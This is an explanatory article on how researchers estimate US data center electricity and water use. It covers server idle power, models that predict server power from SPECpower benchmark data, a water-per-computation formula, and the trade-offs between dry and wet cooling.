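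A server's average power depends on how much it draws when idle and how heavily it is used. A hypothetical AI server that draws 7 kW when working hard and 2 kW when idle averages 4 kW at 40% utilization. At 20% it averages 3 kW, more than half of it from idling. If the idle power were 3 kW and utilization 30%, the average would be 4.2 kW. Smith and colleagues tested a similar change, raising idle power from 20% to 30% of the server's rated maximum and inference utilization from 20% to 30%. This raised the 2030 total to 782 TWh, a larger increase than any other single change they tried produced.

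The evidence on idle power is thin. Measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory and a hardware architect at a chip manufacturer supported the 20% figure, but other industry experts suggested that idle power could reach 50% in commercial data centers, where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. Operators could settle the question by publishing meter readings.

The IEA used a broadly similar method in 2025 but projected only about 430 TWh for US data centers in 2030, a third less than Smith and colleagues did. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments. Their figure may be somewhat high because they had no data on how many custom AI chips go abroad and assumed that all of them stay in the United States.

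Forecasts for 2030 also go beyond the period that orders can support. According to the Environmental Law Institute slides, chip orders and facilities under construction can support forecasts for three to four years, and anything longer is "anyone's guess". The shipment data behind the 2026 update runs only to late 2025, so its 2028 estimate deserves more confidence than its 2030 estimate.

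## What do his 2025 studies of servers and water use show?

Lei's 2025 server study shows that an analyst can predict a server's power from its specification sheet with an average error of about 10%, but only when similar servers are already on the market. His 2025 water study shows that the water consumed per unit of computing depends on the servers and the power grid as well as the cooling system.

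### Predicting power from a specification sheet

Earlier server models were usually accurate or widely applicable, but not both. The accurate ones fitted only one or a few machines, and some needed measurements from a running server. One model that covered many servers was off by 25.7% on average. In the server study, published in March 2025, Lei and colleagues aimed to build a model that would work for a machine they had never measured, using only data that manufacturers publish.

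Their data came from SPECpower_ssj2008, a public database of server tests. Each test runs a standard Java program and records the server's power draw and how much work it completes. By December 2023 the database covered 949 servers, the oldest from 2004, each measured at 11 load levels from idle to 100%.

The models use up to 15 inputs. Eight describe the processors, including the number of chips, the cores per chip and the clock speed. The others cover memory, storage drives, the date the hardware became available and the load. Lei and colleagues used the models to predict a server's power at a given load, its maximum throughput (operations per second at full load) and its efficiency.

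They trained the models on 80% of the servers, tuned them on 10% and kept the last 10% for testing. They put all the readings from one server in the same group. If they had shuffled individual readings, a model could have been trained on a server's power at 40% and 60% load and then tested on the same server at 50%, which is easy to estimate from the other two. This problem, called data leakage, makes a model look better than it is. Some leakage is still possible, since a manufacturer may submit several almost identical machines.

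Lei and colleagues compared linear regression, a Gaussian process (a statistical method that fits flexible curves), a neural network, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and XGBoost (which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). XGBoost gave the best results for all three predictions, with average errors of about 10% or less even on servers that weren't in its training data.

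To find out which inputs mattered, the researchers scrambled one at a time and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. Load and hardware date ranked high. The number of memory modules and processor chips mattered for power, and cores per chip mattered for efficiency, while storage made less difference. Newer servers drew more power at full load but did more work per watt, and they used a smaller share of their maximum power when idle. These results are correlations, so removing half of a server's memory modules might not save as much power as the model implies, because a server with many modules is probably a bigger machine in other ways too.

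### Why a lightly loaded server wastes energy

Lei and colleagues define a server's efficiency as the work it does divided by the power it draws:

efficiency = load × maximum throughput ÷ power at that load

Suppose the server in the earlier example, which draws 100 watts when idle and 300 watts at full load, has a maximum throughput of 3 million operations per second.

| Load | Power (watts) | Operations per second | Operations per second per watt | Joules per million operations |
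|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | 300,000 | 2,500 | 400 |
| 40% | 180 | 1,200,000 | 6,667 | 150 |
| 100% | 300 | 3,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

At 10% load, the server does a tenth of the work on 40% of the power. Ten servers at this load would draw 1,200 watts to do what one fully loaded server could do with 300. Most of the saving comes as the load rises from 10% to 40%. In their 2024 preprint on water, Lei and colleagues found the same pattern in the benchmark data, where energy per unit of computing fell more slowly once utilization passed 40%.

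The preprint also counts servers that are switched on but do no work. If 30% of the servers in this example sat idle while the rest ran at 40% load, the average energy per million operations would rise from 150 to 186 joules.

### The forecasting test

The 10% error applies to servers from the same period as the training data. National projections need figures for servers that don't exist yet, so Lei and colleagues ran a second test. They chose a baseline year between 2010 and 2022, trained and tuned the models only on servers released before that year, and predicted figures for servers released one to five years after it.

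Accuracy fell quickly, with average errors passing 20% beyond two years. At that range, the predictions were worse than using the mean of the servers being predicted. That comparison is a little unfair to the predictions, because a forecaster wouldn't know the mean of future servers. But Lei and colleagues also gave the predictions an advantage, because they chose the best algorithm for each forecast period using its results on the test data, which a real forecaster couldn't do.

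Part of the problem is that models built from decision trees can't extend a trend much beyond their training data. If the fastest server in that data does 5 million operations per second, the model has little basis for predicting 10 million. Other algorithms can extend a trend, but the trend may change when manufacturers introduce a new chip design.

Lei and colleagues concluded that their approach may not be suitable for forecasting. They warned analysts and policymakers that "predictions based on historical information are susceptible to substantial errors and uncertainties". Two years is a short horizon in this field, where Berkeley Lab projects four to six years ahead. The test is a good reason to prefer wide ranges to a single figure, but it doesn't show that the lab's projections are wrong, since the lab also uses shipment forecasts and expert advice.

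### What the benchmark leaves out

SPECpower results may make servers look more efficient than they are in use, because manufacturers run the test under controlled conditions and often tune their machines for it. In the preprint, Lei and colleagues noted a concern that even the least efficient servers in the database may be better than the typical server on the market. A 10% error against the benchmark could therefore be larger in a working data center.

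The bigger gap is in predictions for AI servers, because the benchmark measures a Java workload on general-purpose servers and none of the model's inputs describes a GPU or other AI chip. For an AI server, the model would base its prediction on the ordinary processors and memory, even though the AI chips may draw most of the power. Lei and colleagues suggested adding chip type and workload to future models. They also suggested using data from operating data centers, which would help with conventional servers too.

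### Water per unit of computing

In June 2025, Lei, Jun Lu, Shehabi and Masanet published *The water use of data center workloads*, which measures water use per unit of computing instead of per kWh. The 2024 preprint gives the derivation.

Source WUE already covers the water consumed on site and at power plants for each kWh of IT electricity. Multiplying it by the electricity a server needs for one unit of computing gives:

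water per unit of computing = (site WUE + PUE × water consumption factor) × server energy per unit of computing

The part in brackets is the source WUE. The formula counts only servers as IT equipment, so it leaves out the water associated with storage and network devices.

The preprint's equation for server energy appears to multiply by 3.6 where it should divide by 3.6 million. Watts divided by operations per second gives joules per operation, and dividing joules by 3.6 million converts them to kWh. A constant error of this kind would change the absolute figures but not the comparisons between data centers.

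The formula can reverse a ranking based on site WUE. For example, a hypothetical cloud data center has a site WUE of 0.6 and a PUE of 1.2, while a small older one has a site WUE of 0.1 and a PUE of 1.8. Both use a grid with a water factor of 2 liters per kWh and servers like the one in the table, but the cloud servers run at 40% load and the older site's at 10%. For a trillion operations, the cloud data center would consume about 42 kWh of server electricity and 125 liters of water. The older site would consume 111 kWh and 411 liters, more than three times as much water, although its site WUE is one-sixth as high.

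### When dry cooling saves water

The formula also shows when an operator can save water overall by switching to dry cooling. Suppose a data center with wet cooling has a site WUE of 1.0 and a PUE of 1.2, while the same data center with dry cooling would have a site WUE of 0 and a PUE of 1.4. The servers are the same, so only the part in brackets matters. With f as the water consumption factor, the two designs break even when:

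1.0 + 1.2f = 1.4f

This puts the break-even point at a grid water factor of 5 liters per kWh. Dry cooling consumes less water overall on grids below that factor and more on grids above it. At a factor of 2, wet cooling consumes a total of 3.4 liters per kWh of IT electricity and dry cooling consumes 2.8. At a factor of 8, wet cooling consumes 10.6 and dry cooling consumes 11.2.

The thermoelectric factors that Lei and colleagues cite, 0.18 to 2.0 liters per kWh, are all well below 5, so dry cooling would save water wherever such plants supply the power. For hydropower, the result can depend on how reservoir evaporation is counted. Masanet gives two US factors from the same source. The higher one, 84 liters per kWh, assigns all of a reservoir's evaporation to electricity. The lower one, 4.32, subtracts the evaporation that would have happened without the dam and divides the rest equally among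 the reservoir's uses. Wet cooling uses less water overall with the higher factor, while dry cooling uses slightly less with the lower one.

A simulation of a Michigan data center with 200 megawatts of IT equipment supports the general pattern. In *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid*, Garrett Alston, Nancy Love and Rabab Haider compared a water-cooled chiller with an air-cooled one. The air-cooled chiller cut onsite water consumption by 97% but raised both electricity use and water consumption at power plants by 32%. Total water consumption still fell by 44%.

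Their figures imply a break-even factor of about 6.4 liters of water per kWh, while generating the electricity in the simulation consumed only about 1.5 liters per kWh. They set hydropower's factor to zero, reasoning that a reservoir evaporates about the same amount whether or not a new data center draws power. They also chose pessimistic efficiency values for both chillers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the result.

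A third design, combining an airside economizer with a water-cooled chiller, used the least electricity but consumed 17% more water in total than the air-cooled chiller. An operator in Michigan would have to decide whether saving water or saving electricity mattered more.

The trade-off may matter less for new AI data centers. If their servers can be cooled with warm liquid, as Masanet expects, dry cooling doesn't have to raise the PUE. A dry design with a PUE of 1.15 would consume less water than the wet one above on any grid.

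### A range of more than 10,000-fold

The published study found that the water consumed per unit of computing varied by a factor of more than 10,000. Differences in the water consumed per kWh of server electricity accounted for a factor of more than 1,000, and differences in how much computing servers do per kWh accounted for a factor of about 10. The study's formula multiplies these two factors.

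Few operators could change their water use by nearly that much. In the preprint, wind had the lowest water consumption factor and hydropower the highest. The cited hydropower factors reach 1,194 liters per kWh, and the published range probably depends on similar extremes. The cited thermoelectric factors differ only about 11-fold. The 10-fold difference in computing per kWh may be more useful to an operator, who can buy efficient servers and keep them busy even if the local grid offers no choice of power source.

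*The water use of data center workloads* ranks eight influences in this order:

1. server efficiency
2. the grid's water consumption factor
3. server utilization
4. type of cooling system
5. efficiency of the cooling and power equipment
6. climate zone
7. percentage of inactive servers
8. how often the operator replaces servers

The preprint had ranked the water consumption factor first, utilization second and server efficiency third. It used a sensitivity analysis, which varies all the inputs together and estimates how much each contributes to the variation in the result. Such rankings depend on the range the analyst allows for each input. Including reservoirs with extreme evaporation makes the grid's water consumption factor matter more, and including more inefficient servers does the same for server efficiency. The order of the top three therefore isn't settled, but both versions rank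 all three above the cooling system, which gets most of the attention in public arguments about data center water.

In the preprint, Lei and his co-authors measured server efficiency by comparing servers from the same year, so the low rank for replacing servers suggests that choosing an efficient model matters more than replacing servers often. It doesn't mean that old servers are harmless. Lei and his co-authors conclude that there is "no single recipe" for reducing water use. At a site powered by wind, nearly all the water consumption is onsite, so the cooling system deserves the most attention. At a site with a high water consumption factor, saving electricity matters more.

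### Which power plants respond?

Recent work supports counting the water that power plants consume. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes research by Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici of Harvard on 472 large US data centers. They estimated that these centers consume about 300 billion liters of water a year, roughly three-quarters of it through electricity generation. Masanet lists their national factor for electricity's water use as 1.11 liters per kWh, excluding hydropower, so electricity's large share doesn't seem to depend on reservoir evaporation.

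The method for calculating that water use is more contested. Alston and colleagues name Lei's 2025 water study among those that use an average factor for the grid. Wind and solar farms usually can't produce more to supply a new data center because they already run whenever the weather allows, so plants with spare capacity, often gas-fired, have to increase their output. The water these plants consume may differ considerably from the grid average, and it changes with the season. In the Michigan simulation, the water consumed per kWh of added electricity varied by about 50% from month to month.

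The criticism also applies to the preprint's advice to use wind or solar power. A data center that buys power from an existing wind farm may leave other customers to draw on gas plants. The water saving is more convincing if the purchase leads someone to build a new wind farm.

The formula remains valid despite this criticism, because an analyst can replace the average factor with one for the plants that respond and calculate it month by month. Masanet's 2026 review uses an equation of the same form, with separate values for each place and period. He co-authored Lei's study, so this isn't independent support, but the equation is simple accounting and the dispute is over which numbers to use.

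Average factors also don't show where the water comes from. Alston and colleagues simulated three proposed data centers in southeast Michigan and found that power plants accounted for 43% of the water consumed, much of it in river basins elsewhere in the state. Their model divides Michigan's grid into only four regions, so it can't locate these effects precisely.

The server study cites Lei's earlier work on location, *Geospatial assessment of water footprints for hyperscale data centers in the United States*, which he and five co-authors published in *Journal of Physics: Conference Series* in 2023. Alston and colleagues list the 2023 paper among studies that accounted for cooling technology, climate and regional water availability, but make the same objection to its grid factors.

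### Local limits and hot days

Water per unit of computing can fall while a data center's total consumption rises. If an operator halves the water per operation and triples the number of operations, the site consumes 50% more water. Lei and colleagues acknowledged this in the preprint and recommended using their measure alongside total site water use.

Annual totals can also hide the peak demand that a water utility has to plan for. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that a data center's water use on its busiest day is often six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten times. A site that takes in 365 million liters a year averages 1 million a day, but the utility might need capacity for 6 million on a hot July day. Two sites with the same annual WUE could therefore need very different pipes and treatment plants.

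Some utilities don't have that capacity. Han and colleagues describe a developer who asked for 6 million gallons a day in Newton County, Georgia, which could have used up the county's surplus. Dry cooling would avoid the problem but increase electricity demand in the same hot weather, when the power grid is also most strained. At one planned group of data centers in Louisiana, evaporative cooling is expected to cut electricity demand at those times by 25–35% compared with dry cooling. A town with plenty of water and a weak grid might reasonably prefer evaporative cooling even if it consumes more water over the year.

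Of the 31 studies that Masanet reviewed, only the one by Han and colleagues calculated peak water demand. About 40% of the studies included some analysis of water scarcity.

Better formulas won't help much without better data from operators. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* (2026), a review funded by Amazon Web Services and posted on Koomey's website, covers the 20 largest data center operators. Seven of them publish no WUE. Some of the others count all the water they take in, some count only what they consume, and some don't specify. Han and colleagues estimate that data centers evaporate about 75% of the water they take in, so an analyst who mistook intake for consumption would overstate a typical site's WUE by about a third.
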